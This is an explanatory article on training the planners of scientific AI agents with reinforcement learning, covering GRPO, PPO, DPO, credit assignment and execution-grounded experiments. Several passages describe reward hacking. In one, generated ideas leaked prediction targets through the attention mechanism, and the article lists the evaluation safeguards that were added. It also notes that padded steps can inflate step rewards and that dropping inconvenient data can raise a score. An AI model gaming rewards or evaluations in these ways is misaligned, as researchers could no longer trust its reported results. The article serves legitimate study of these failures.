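# Training the planners of scientific agents by reinforcement learning from experimental outcomes and preferences

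## Scientific agents and the planners inside them

A scientific agent is an AI system that plans research steps, carries them out through software tools or laboratory instruments, and uses the results to choose further steps. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chemists use scientific agents to look for better reaction conditions, and machine-learning researchers use them to look for better ways of training other models. The planner is the part of the agent that decides what to try next. It outputs a plan, which may be an idea, a single proposed experiment or a sequence of steps.

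Many developers build the planner by giving an existing language model written instructions. Others train it by reinforcement learning, in which the planner produces many plans, each plan receives a score, and training makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is the hard part because a research plan may take weeks to test, whereas a computer can check many mathematical answers instantly. A single test may also measure only some of what makes a plan valuable.

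### The four parts of an agent

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 120 papers and divides the typical scientific agent into four parts. The planner breaks a request into steps. The memory holds the record of earlier steps, outside databases, and what the language model learned in its original training. The action space is the set of operations the agent can perform, such as searching the literature, running code or driving a robot. The verifier checks the results, and it can be a second pass by the same model, a separate critic model, a human expert, a simulator or an instrument. Results that pass go into memory, and the planner plans again until the verifier accepts the outcome.

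Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, describe a search that fits this scheme fairly well. They wanted to join a nitrogen-containing ring to an aromatic molecule by a coupling reaction that nobody had reported for those starting materials, and to get a high yield, meaning a large share of the maximum product theoretically possible. They had to choose a base, a solvent and, most importantly, a ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves. Their planner was Chemma, a language model they had trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions.

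In the first round, the chemists tested nine ligands, two suggested by Chemma and seven they picked themselves. The chemists ran the reactions and so served as the action space. The measured yield served as the verifier and an electronic laboratory notebook as the memory. Every yield was below 15%. Zhang and colleagues then turned the results into ranked pairs (this ligand did better than that one) and trained Chemma further on them. After this training, Chemma suggested three new ligands, and one of them, a bulky phosphine called PAd<sub>3</sub>, gave a yield of 67%. A third round with other solvents did not improve the yield. The whole search took no more than 15 runs.

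The experiment cannot establish how much of the increase from under 15% to 67% came from the retraining, because the chemists also changed the solvent from *p*-xylene to 1,4-dioxane between the first and second rounds.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

The easiest way to get better plans is to improve the prompt without changing the model. Ren and colleagues list six kinds of prompting. Some prompts contain a fixed template for the work, and some bring in retrieved papers or data. Others ask the model to criticize its own plan, compare several candidate plans, or write the plan as executable code, and still others divide the planning among several copies of the model with different roles. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, uses a fixed template. Its planner is OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt that offers four commands, for searching the web, running Python, reading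 documentation and running an experiment.

Language models can choose experiments well with prompting alone. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) had language models choose reaction conditions, without further training, from six datasets in which chemists had already measured the outcomes. They compared the models with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next experiment by weighing expected outcome against uncertainty. The best language models matched or beat it on all five datasets with a single objective, and their advantage was largest where good conditions were rare. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth, which required a trade-off between two yields.

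Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for GPT-4. On a dataset of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, a common way of forming carbon–nitrogen bonds, the best yield GPT-4 found averaged about 93% after 100 experiments, well below what Bayesian optimization reached. Newer models probably explain much of the difference, though the two groups also set up their prompts differently. A trained planner has to beat a prompted one, which improves with every new model release. Some developers have concluded that they should train other parts of the agent instead. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), for instance, describes an agent whose developers trained only the module that writes and runs code, and left planning to existing models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude.

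*S1-NexusAgent* argues that strong general models already plan well, and that the details of calling tools and recovering from errors recur across fields and take less data to learn.

The second route is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good plans or records of past choices and train the model to imitate them. Chemma's 1.28 million questions and answers are training data of this kind. Ren and colleagues note that a planner trained this way behaves steadily on familiar tasks but generalizes poorly to unfamiliar ones. It also inherits any gaps in the records.

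Reinforcement learning drops the example plans and uses scores. Three terms matter here:

- The *policy* is the planner seen as a probability distribution: given the task and the results so far, how likely is it to produce each possible plan?
- The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise.
- A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in, used as the reward, for the scientific value that people really want.

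Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, built a planner that picks a ligand, an additive and a base for a given reaction. The planner is a small neural network rather than a language model. Chemists had already measured the yields of all 3,955 available combinations, so Lee and colleagues could compute the exact probability that the planner's policy gave each choice.

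The network first learned by imitation from a deliberately narrow set of records, with only one of the four ligands for each starting material. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with the full catalogue available. The reward was the negative of the gap between the measured and requested yields, so a smaller gap earned a higher reward. For a requested yield of 90%, the imitating policy missed by 50.0 percentage points on average, not much better than the 57.1 points of random choice. After 2,000 rewards, the average miss had fallen to about 29.9 points. The lowest possible average was 20.6 points, because some starting materials have no combination that comes close to 90%.

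*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger planner, a 27-billion-parameter language model that proposed changes to how other language models are trained. Lin, Wang and colleagues measured how much each proposal lowered the trained model's prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. With a plain prompt, the average proposal raised the error by 7.9. With 300 past experiments added to the prompt, it lowered the error by 4.0. When the planner was trained to imitate the proposals in those experiments, its average proposal raised the error by 12.2, and imitating only the successful ones was worse still. After reinforcement learning, the average proposal lowered the error by 17.1.

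The gap is large, but the imitation arm was weak. The 300 proposals came from a library of known techniques, and nobody had selected them as the best that experts could do. The result is better evidence against copying past experiments of mixed quality than against copying experts.

In both of these studies, the planner makes one choice at a time. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to whole episodes. *SAIL* (2026) describes a scientific agent whose last stage of training rewards the outcome of a task after many steps, including steps where a tool failed or an attempt went wrong. Planning and execution then share one reward, so developers cannot tell from a low score alone whether the plan was bad or the agent carried out a good plan badly.

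### Search leaves the model unchanged

An agent can also improve its plans during a single project by searching at run time, without updating the model's parameters. It proposes a batch of plans, tests them, keeps the best, and puts those back into the prompt with a request for improved versions.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested evolutionary search and reinforcement learning separately. Its system takes a research idea in plain language, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. In one set of experiments, that score guided the evolutionary search. Each new batch combined variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline with ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. Within ten rounds, the search found a recipe that cut the time for training a small language model to a target level from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. In another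 set of experiments, the same kind of score was the reward for reinforcement learning, which changed the parameters of the model that produced the ideas.

A search gives researchers a good recipe and a log of what they tried, but it doesn't change the model, which starts the next problem without that information unless someone puts the log into its prompt. Training changes the model itself, so any improvement may carry over to other problems, though experiments have to test whether it does. The Chemma project combined the two, since the chemists kept the best conditions from each round and also retrained the model. A high score at the end of such a project may come from the search, so it is not enough to show that the planner has learned to plan.

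### Where the reward comes from

Researchers have drawn rewards for planners from five kinds of source.

| Source of the reward | What one score costs | What it measures directly |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | One experiment, in materials, machine time and waiting | The outcome of that plan in that run |
| Predicted result | One call to a predicting model, plus the past experiments it relies on | The model's estimate of the outcome |
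| Information about a hypothesis | One or more experiments, real or simulated, and a way to check the conclusion | How far the evidence settles the question, or whether the agent's verdict is right |
| Preference | An expert's time, or almost nothing where a record such as citations exists | Which of two plans or papers people favoured |
| Rubric (a list of grading criteria) | Writing the criteria, then one call to a grader for each plan | How well the plan meets the criteria, in the grader's judgement |

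Measured results, or outcome rewards, are the rewards most closely tied to what happens in the world, but their cost varies widely between fields. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) notes that one experiment in reaction chemistry can cost more than many runs of the model that proposed it. Lee and colleagues avoided that expense by looking up yields that other chemists had already published. A new reaction would have no published yields, so obtaining 2,000 rewards to train a planner could require running 2,000 reactions in the lab.

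Computer experiments can also be expensive. Lin and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs takes about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A modest course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such runs, or 1,152,000 processor-hours, at a cost of more than $16 million. This cost is the main argument for using predicted results. An outcome predictor, which some authors call a research world model, estimates the result of an experiment without running it, so each reward takes only one call to a language model. The predictor still depends on real experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict outcomes, using over 2,600 experimental records that represent more than 171,000 processor-hours, or roughly 65 hours per record.

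The other three sources suit goals that are hard to express as a single measured quantity. For example, when a scientist wants to know whether a claim is true, an experiment that refutes it is as useful as one that confirms it. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) sets up simulated laboratory tasks of this sort. The agent receives a claimed treatment effect, some existing data and a budget with a price for each new measurement. It runs a replication and commits to a decision, which a verifier checks. For preferences, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as a sign of what the scientific community values. It trains one model to judge which of two papers is better and another to propose ideas in line with such judgements. Rubrics can come from ordinary use. *ScienceBuddy* (2026) presents a research workspace that converts scientists' requests and feedback into tasks and grading criteria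 for further training.

None of the five is equivalent to scientific value. Even a measured yield is a proxy, since a chemist usually wants a method that works on a family of molecules. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their 67% conditions by trying other starting materials, and the yields ranged from 45% to 67%. Si and colleagues knowingly used a proxy. They wanted to shorten the time needed to reach a given prediction error, but runs of very different lengths are awkward to manage, so they fixed each run at 25 minutes and rewarded a low error at the end. The two goals are close, though a recipe whose error falls quickly and then levels off could do well on one and badly on the other.

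### Two claims about trained planners

Ren and colleagues write that planners trained by reinforcement learning from outcomes or preferences can discover new strategies "potentially superior to human expert approaches". Imitation trains a planner to produce plans like those in its examples, whereas a reward based on results favours any plan that works, including plans that no expert would have written down. However, training can only reward plans that the planner actually produces, so even an excellent strategy will almost never receive a score if the planner is very unlikely to propose it.

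They also warn that a poorly designed reward will train the planner toward the wrong goal, and that learning becomes difficult when each reward is expensive to obtain. Solving one of these problems tends to worsen the other, because cheaper rewards are mostly further removed from a real result. The freedom that might let a planner outdo the experts also allows reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without the result that the reward was meant to measure.

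The survey's examples do little to settle the first claim. Several of the systems it lists under reinforcement learning never planned an experiment. ReFT, Step-DPO and Flow-DPO trained models on mathematical reasoning, and PaSa searches the literature. Chemma proposed real experiments, but its best result came in a round when the chemists also changed the solvent.

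## How a score or a comparison changes the planner

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole plan is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters. A reward is a single number that doesn't show what was good about the plan, so what the model learns depends heavily on how the training algorithm turns a few rewards into adjustments.

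### One training step

A step begins with a task, such as finding a change to a training recipe that lowers a model's error. The planner writes several different plans for it, which it can do because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each plan then gets a reward. For each plan, the training software also works out the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make that plan more probable. It weights each direction by a number called the advantage and averages them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this *policy gradient* in a form that amounts to:

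parameter change ∝ average of (advantage × gradient of the plan's log-probability)

An update makes a plan more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The raw reward could be used as the weight instead, but rewards between 0 and 1 would raise the probability of every sampled plan, good or bad, and the better plans would become relatively more probable only over a great many samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as an average reward, makes each update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

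Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the group of plans itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, defines the advantage of plan *i* as:

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage is therefore how much better a plan scored than the other plans for the same task, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Every token in the plan gets the same value. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers to each mathematics question, which is practical when a reward model does the scoring. If every reward requires an experiment, a group of 64 requires 64 experiments. The cost estimate by Lin and colleagues reaches 25,600 training runs with groups of only eight.

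### A group of eight plans

In this invented example, a planner proposes eight changes to a training recipe. Four are small tweaks, such as a slightly lower learning rate, and score 0.50 each. The other four are ambitious redesigns. Three crash and score 0, while the fourth works and scores 0.69. The mean reward across all eight is 0.336 and the standard deviation is 0.267.

| Plans | Reward each | Reward minus mean, each | Sum for the row | Advantage each, after division |
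|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tweaks | 0.50 | +0.164 | +0.655 | +0.61 |
| Three redesigns that crash | 0 | −0.336 | −1.009 | −1.26 |
| One redesign that works | 0.69 | +0.354 | +0.354 | +1.32 |

The working redesign has the largest advantage, so training raises the probability of its exact wording more than that of any single tweak. But the planner will almost never write that exact plan again. The features that plans share carry over to the next task, such as opening with a proposal to replace a component rather than adjust a setting, and the advantages of the plans that share a feature add up. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the tweaks total +0.655 and the redesigns −0.655, so the planner moves towards tweaks even though the best plan was a redesign. The division multiplies both totals by the same positive number, so it cannot reverse the direction.

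The algorithm is working as designed. It raises the average reward, and the tweaks average 0.50 while the redesigns average 0.17. A researcher who tests eight plans and keeps the best one cares about the maximum. The redesigns would match the tweaks on average if about 72% of them worked rather than 25%, with each success still scoring 0.69, or if the single success scored 2.0.

The shift can also reinforce itself. After a few such steps the planner proposes fewer redesigns, so it has fewer chances to produce one that works and to learn what separates it from the ones that crash. Eventually the planner's output can narrow to a few plans that score reliably. Researchers have observed this narrowing, called diversity collapse, in planners trained on experiments that run as code.

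### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division in the GRPO formula determines which tasks change the planner most. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive this effect for rewards of 1 or 0. If *k* plans out of *G* succeed, the update points from the failures towards the successes, and its size is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. With eight plans, this factor is 0.50 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success and zero when all succeed or all fail.

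Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are common, and they do not change the planner. A planner that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will have no successes in about 66% of groups of eight. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of same-score groups at 44%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because it weights questions differently according to how hard they are. The variant Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean. For pass-or-fail rewards, this makes the size of the update proportional to the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation. A group with one success in eight then counts for 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this as a drawback, since a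 rare success on a hard question may be valuable to learn from. That objection has some force for a planner meant to find unusual strategies.

Most experiments, however, give graded and noisy results, and the division can then do real harm. If eight nearly identical tweaks score between 0.500 and 0.501, the differences may be only random variation between runs, yet the division makes their advantages as large as those in the group of tweaks and redesigns. For a similar reason, Lin and colleagues subtract only the group mean. They first scale the rewards for each task, using, among other things, how much the reference run varies between random seeds. A group of proposals with nearly equal rewards then produces only a small update.

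### Limits on how far the planner moves

The rewards in a group are for plans that the planner wrote before it was updated. After its parameters have changed a lot, those plans are no longer a representative sample of what it would write. But discarding them after one small update is wasteful, especially when each reward took hours to obtain.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced, allows several updates from the same batch by limiting what each token can gain. Let *r* be the token's probability under the current planner divided by its probability when the planner wrote it. Training maximizes the average of:

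min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε usually set to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, or one with a negative advantage 20% less probable, moving it further in that direction brings no gain. Because the formula takes the minimum, a change for the worse still counts in full. Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where the untrained policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The average score was −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2.

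GRPO kept PPO's clipped objective but dropped the value model, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward to expect from each point in the text. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a reward. GRPO instead uses a group average as the baseline, which takes less memory and computation. But a good value model can give different parts of a plan different advantages, which GRPO in its basic form cannot do.

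The second limit is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently the planner and the starting model spread their probability. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the planner near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, a planner trained on an imperfect reward model is more likely to be overoptimized, meaning that training keeps raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving.

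Mathematically, the best possible planner under this penalty has a simple form:

final probability of a plan ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the eight plans were the only ones available and started out equally likely, the working redesign would end up with about 62% of the probability at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it would get only 22%, and the tweaks together would get 61%. So when the penalty is weak, the move towards tweaks arises because training works from a few samples and adjusts shared parameters instead of setting each plan's probability separately, not because the objective favours tweaks. By the same formula, a plan that starts out a thousand times less probable than another needs a reward higher by 6.9 × β to become equally probable.

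*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a widely used revision of GRPO. Its developers dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. They also scored answers by a fixed rule, so there was no reward model to exploit. A planner trained against a predictor or a judge lacks that protection. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains such a planner, rewarding it by the share of comparisons its idea wins, and keeps the KL penalty.

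Another change is meant to keep unlikely tokens in use. With ε = 0.2, a token of probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token of probability 0.9 can rise almost to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, but the less likely token can still rise only to 0.0128 before clipping.

DAPO also discards groups in which every answer got the same reward, and samples new ones until the batch is full. Finally, it averages the loss over all tokens in the group, whereas GRPO averages within each answer first. GRPO's averaging gives each token in a long failed answer a smaller penalty than it would get in a short one, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests this helps explain why answers grow longer during training.

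On a mathematics competition, the DAPO developers' plain GRPO run scored 30% and their full recipe scored 50%. When they added the changes one at a time, discarding uniform groups raised the score most, from 42% to 50%, and the higher clipping limit added two points. Each change's gain might have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

The rule of discarding groups whose plans all score the same suits mathematics better than experimental science. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that the rule requires more samples, and for a scientific planner the extra samples are experiments whose results nobody uses. Measured results rarely tie exactly, so the rule would mostly remove groups in which every plan crashed.

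Another part of the recipe, the handling of overlong answers, may matter more. DAPO found that leaving out answers that exceeded the length limit, instead of penalizing them, raised the score from 30% to 36%. Treating crashes the same way would reverse the result of the eight-plan example. With the three crashed plans removed, the mean becomes 0.538, each tweak gets −0.038 and the working redesign gets +0.152, so the planner moves towards redesigns. However, it would have no incentive to write plans that run.

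### Learning from comparisons

Experts often find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give either of them a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each plan has a hidden score *s*, and that the chance of one plan beating another depends only on the difference:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s<sub>a</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give each plan a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring plan 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores show only which plans are better and by how much, not whether any of them is good.

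To build a reward model from an expert's choices between pairs of plans, developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They train it to make the expert's choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(winner beats loser) over all the pairs. The correction is large when the model scores the expert's choice 1 lower than the rejected plan, which corresponds to a probability of only 27%, and tiny when the model already gives that choice 99%. The trained reward model can score any new plan, and its scores replace measured results in the planner's training step.

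The assumption of one hidden score is strong. An expert might prefer plan A to plan B for its originality, B to C because it is easier to carry out, and C to A because it is cheaper. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Comparisons also discard the size of a difference. If a chemist turns measured yields into ranked pairs, as in the Chemma project, a pair with yields of 14% and 15% looks the same as a pair with 14% and 67%.

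Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best planner under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. A plan's reward then equals β × log(final probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every plan for that task. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the planner being trained and its starting version:

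loss = −log σ( β × [log(p<sub>w</sub>/q<sub>w</sub>) − log(p<sub>l</sub>/q<sub>l</sub>)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, *p* is a plan's probability under the current planner, *q* is its probability under the starting model, and the subscripts mark the winner and the loser. At the start, *p* equals *q* for every plan, so the predicted chance that the winner wins is 50%. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises that prediction to about 53%. Training keeps pushing the prediction up, with most weight on the pairs that the planner still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

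Direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a reward model in the original DPO paper's tests, which covered sentiment control, summarization and short dialogues with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler to run, because the planner doesn't generate new plans during training. But DPO learns only from pairs that someone has already compared, so a new kind of scientific plan gets no feedback until someone collects more comparisons. A reward model can score the new plan immediately, though perhaps wrongly.

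### Sharing one result among many steps

So far each plan has been a single proposal with its own reward. An agent that carries out a whole project makes many decisions before any result arrives, and the training algorithm has to divide the credit among them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this credit assignment problem. Agents typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of an output from the model and a response from its tools. GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage. If a bad tool call at turn 3 makes the run fail, GRPO also penalizes the dozens of sound decisions that followed. In a successful run, it rewards formatting the final table as much as choosing the right experiment. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal about any one decision is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than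 in a single-turn task.

An outcome reward also cannot distinguish a bad plan from bad execution. If one of the crashed redesigns was a good idea whose code had a bug in the last line, training discourages the idea as much as the bug.

Step-level rewards are meant to correct this by scoring each step separately, usually with a second model called a process reward model. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, the software standardizes the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the standardized scores from that point onwards. According to *TRCA* (2026), process reward models need either many steps labelled by people or software that repeatedly restarts the task from the middle. In mathematics, the software can have a model finish the same half-written proof many times and count how often it succeeds, but a chemist would need an identical half-finished reaction for each attempt.

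Step scores also give the planner a new way to game the reward. If its reward is the sum of its step scores, it can earn more by adding safe, reasonable-looking steps that achieve nothing. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values a position by its lowest-scoring remaining step, so that extra steps cannot make up for an error.

Turn-level credit instead measures how much each turn contributed to the final result. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, it uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compute the probability of the correct answer given everything the agent has read so far. A call that halves the remaining gap gets a credit of log 2, a useless call gets zero, and a misleading one gets a negative credit. These basic credits add up to the total progress between start and finish,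 so extra searches cannot inflate the sum. The method then spreads each gain back over the few turns before it, because a search may help only when the agent opens the page it found.

Tao and colleagues added this credit to the ordinary outcome reward. Across four benchmarks, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 29.5 with GRPO alone to 34.0, and that of a 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 32.5 to 38.1. On one benchmark, the smaller agent scored 30.0 with GRPO alone, 35.6 with the best weighting of the credit, and 31.1 with the heaviest. Its score fell to 28.9 when the credit was spread over too many turns. Each setting in these comparisons was trained only once, so the small differences mean little, but the advantage over GRPO held for both model sizes.

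The method needs a short answer that the trainers already know, which is available for settled scientific questions but not for open ones. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having a judge model weight the turns, while keeping the overall size of the update unchanged. Turn-level rewards can also be too fine-grained to be reliable, according to *HISR* (2026), which instead assigns rewards to longer segments that match sub-goals.

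Researchers disagree somewhat about what step-level rewards are for. Zhang treats process reward models as one more way of dividing credit for the final outcome among the steps. *C3* (2026) separates how much a step contributed to the result from whether the step was desirable. In science, the two can differ sharply. Running a control experiment is good practice even when it leaves the main result unchanged, while dropping an inconvenient data point is bad practice but may raise the score. *C3* leaves the division of credit unchanged, then reduces any positive advantage assigned to undesirable behaviour.

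Even an accurate log of every action may not be enough to assign credit. Zhang proves that a log that omits something relevant can leave open whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a robot dries its solvent whenever a sensor reads damp, the log does not record the sensor's reading, and every run succeeds. The damp runs might have failed without drying, or they might have worked anyway and drying would have ruined the other runs. The log is the same in both cases, and only running the reaction with and without drying under the same conditions would show which is true.

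## Rewards from experiments that run as code

Machine learning is the easiest field in which to obtain outcome rewards because much of its research consists of running programs. A researcher changes the code that trains a model, runs it and reads off a score, and another program can do each of these steps. A computer can also rerun the experiment from exactly the same starting point any number of times, which a chemist can never do with a reaction.

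Si and colleagues built a system of this kind for two open-ended research problems and used it to train a planner. Training raised the average score of the planner's ideas but not the score of its best ones.

### How an idea becomes a score

The planner writes a research idea in ordinary language. A program called the implementer sends the idea and the existing code to a coding model and asks for ten versions of the required edit. If an edit cannot be applied to the code, the coding model gets the error log and revises the edit, up to two times. The implementer passes on the first edit that can be applied. A scheduler then finds free graphics processors, and a worker runs the experiment on them and uploads the results. Those results are used to train the planner but not the coding model.

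This procedure checks that an edit fits the code, but not that it carries out the idea faithfully, so a good idea can get a low score because the edit implements it badly.

The pre-training task starts from the code of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a prediction error, or loss, of 3.28 in the shortest possible time. In the planner's version, every run lasts 25 minutes. The post-training task is to make an existing model of 1.5 billion parameters better at mathematics within a fixed time. Its starting code is an implementation of GRPO, so the planner, which itself learns by GRPO, is looking for improvements on GRPO. The rewards are:

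- Pre-training: 1 / loss
- Post-training: the highest accuracy on a validation set during the run
- Either task, if the run fails: 0

The unmodified code reaches a loss of 3.255 on the first task, which gives a reward of 0.307, and an accuracy of 48.0% on the second, which gives a reward of 0.480.

Si and colleagues also had to protect the measurements, because during development several ideas changed the model's attention mechanism in a way that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. The final system freezes the evaluation settings, makes the model predict one token at a time in the last check, and keeps the post-training validation code in a file the coding model cannot open.

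In a test before any training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas, and 90% of them ran successfully on the pre-training task and 84% on the post-training task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, the figures fell to 78% and 42%. A reward of zero therefore depends a good deal on which model writes the code, not only on the idea.

### The average rose and the maximum did not

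The planner was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. Si and colleagues trained it with standard GRPO, using a single prompt for each task and very large groups of ideas. A post-training run needs one graphics processor and a pre-training run needs eight, so scoring one group in parallel required 256 processors for post-training and 1,024 for pre-training. At 25 minutes per run, each group of pre-training ideas took about 427 processor-hours.

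| | Post-training task | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 256 | 128 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343, after 40 epochs | 0.246, after 68 epochs |
| Reward of the unmodified code | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Highest reward in each epoch | No clear upward trend | No clear upward trend |

The average reward rose by about a third on one task and a quarter on the other. At the end of training it was still below the reward for the unchanged code, because the average includes failed runs. The highest reward in each epoch, which Si and colleagues consider more important for discovery, went up and down without improving.

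The reasoning the planner wrote before each idea quickly became shorter, although the ideas stayed about the same length. In mathematics, reinforcement learning has often made reasoning longer.

The ideas also became much less varied, which is the diversity collapse we would expect from the example of the eight plans. On the pre-training task, two simple proposals accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of the 128 at the end. One was to replace RMSNorm, a standard way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, with the older LayerNorm. The other was to average the model's parameters over its recent checkpoints.

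### Why simple ideas took over

Si and colleagues suggest that training favours short reasoning and simple ideas because long reasoning tends to produce complex ideas, which are harder to turn into working code. They found that, among ideas from the first 20 epochs, the 30% with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest, consistently across epochs. This is a correlation, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

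The reward formula for the pre-training task strongly favors safe changes over ambitious ones. A crash earns 0, matching the unmodified code's performance earns 0.307, and the best recipe found in the study, with a loss of 3.1407, earns 0.318. Improving from the unmodified code to the best recipe therefore adds only 0.011, about 27 times less than improving from a crash to the unmodified code. An ambitious idea as good as that recipe would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn as much, on average, as a tweak that always runs but improves nothing.

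Fewer crashes could account for the whole increase in average reward. The average would rise from 0.194 to 0.246 if the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80% and each of those ideas only matched the unmodified code. The fall in average loss that Si and colleagues report, from 5.150 to 4.066, does not show that the trained models got better, because those figures match the reciprocals of the average rewards. Those averages include zeros for ideas that crashed.

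The scale of the reward cannot be the only cause, though, because the maximum did not rise on the post-training task either. That task leaves far more room above the baseline: the best known result receives a reward of 0.694, compared with 0.480 for the baseline.

The two obvious places to intervene are the coding model and the training objective. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) turned this result into a test question about what to study next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective, on the grounds that over 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to improve the coding agent because the complex ideas were the ones that failed. This is the direction the test attributes to the original researchers. The evidence partly supports both choices. A coding model that never failed would remove the penalty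 on complexity, but ordinary GRPO would still raise the average rather than the maximum. Other researchers have therefore worked on objectives aimed at the best plan.

Si and colleagues tried three quick remedies on the post-training task:

- They put ideas and results from the previous epoch into the prompt. This brought no significant improvement.
- They added a bonus for longer output, capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising.
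- They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous epoch. The ideas stayed about as varied as before and the reward rose, but not markedly more than without the penalty.

They stopped all three early, so a longer run might have shown a benefit. Counting shared words is also a weak test of variety, because a planner can describe the same method in many ways. When Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a planner on a learned judge's scores, measures of variety in wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18–29%. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in automated research loops that edit code and use the measured result of running it instead of a learned judge's score.

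### Search on the same tasks

Si and colleagues ran an evolutionary search on both tasks, generating 50 ideas per round for post-training and 80 for pre-training. Half of the ideas in the second round were variations on earlier successes, and that share grew in later rounds.

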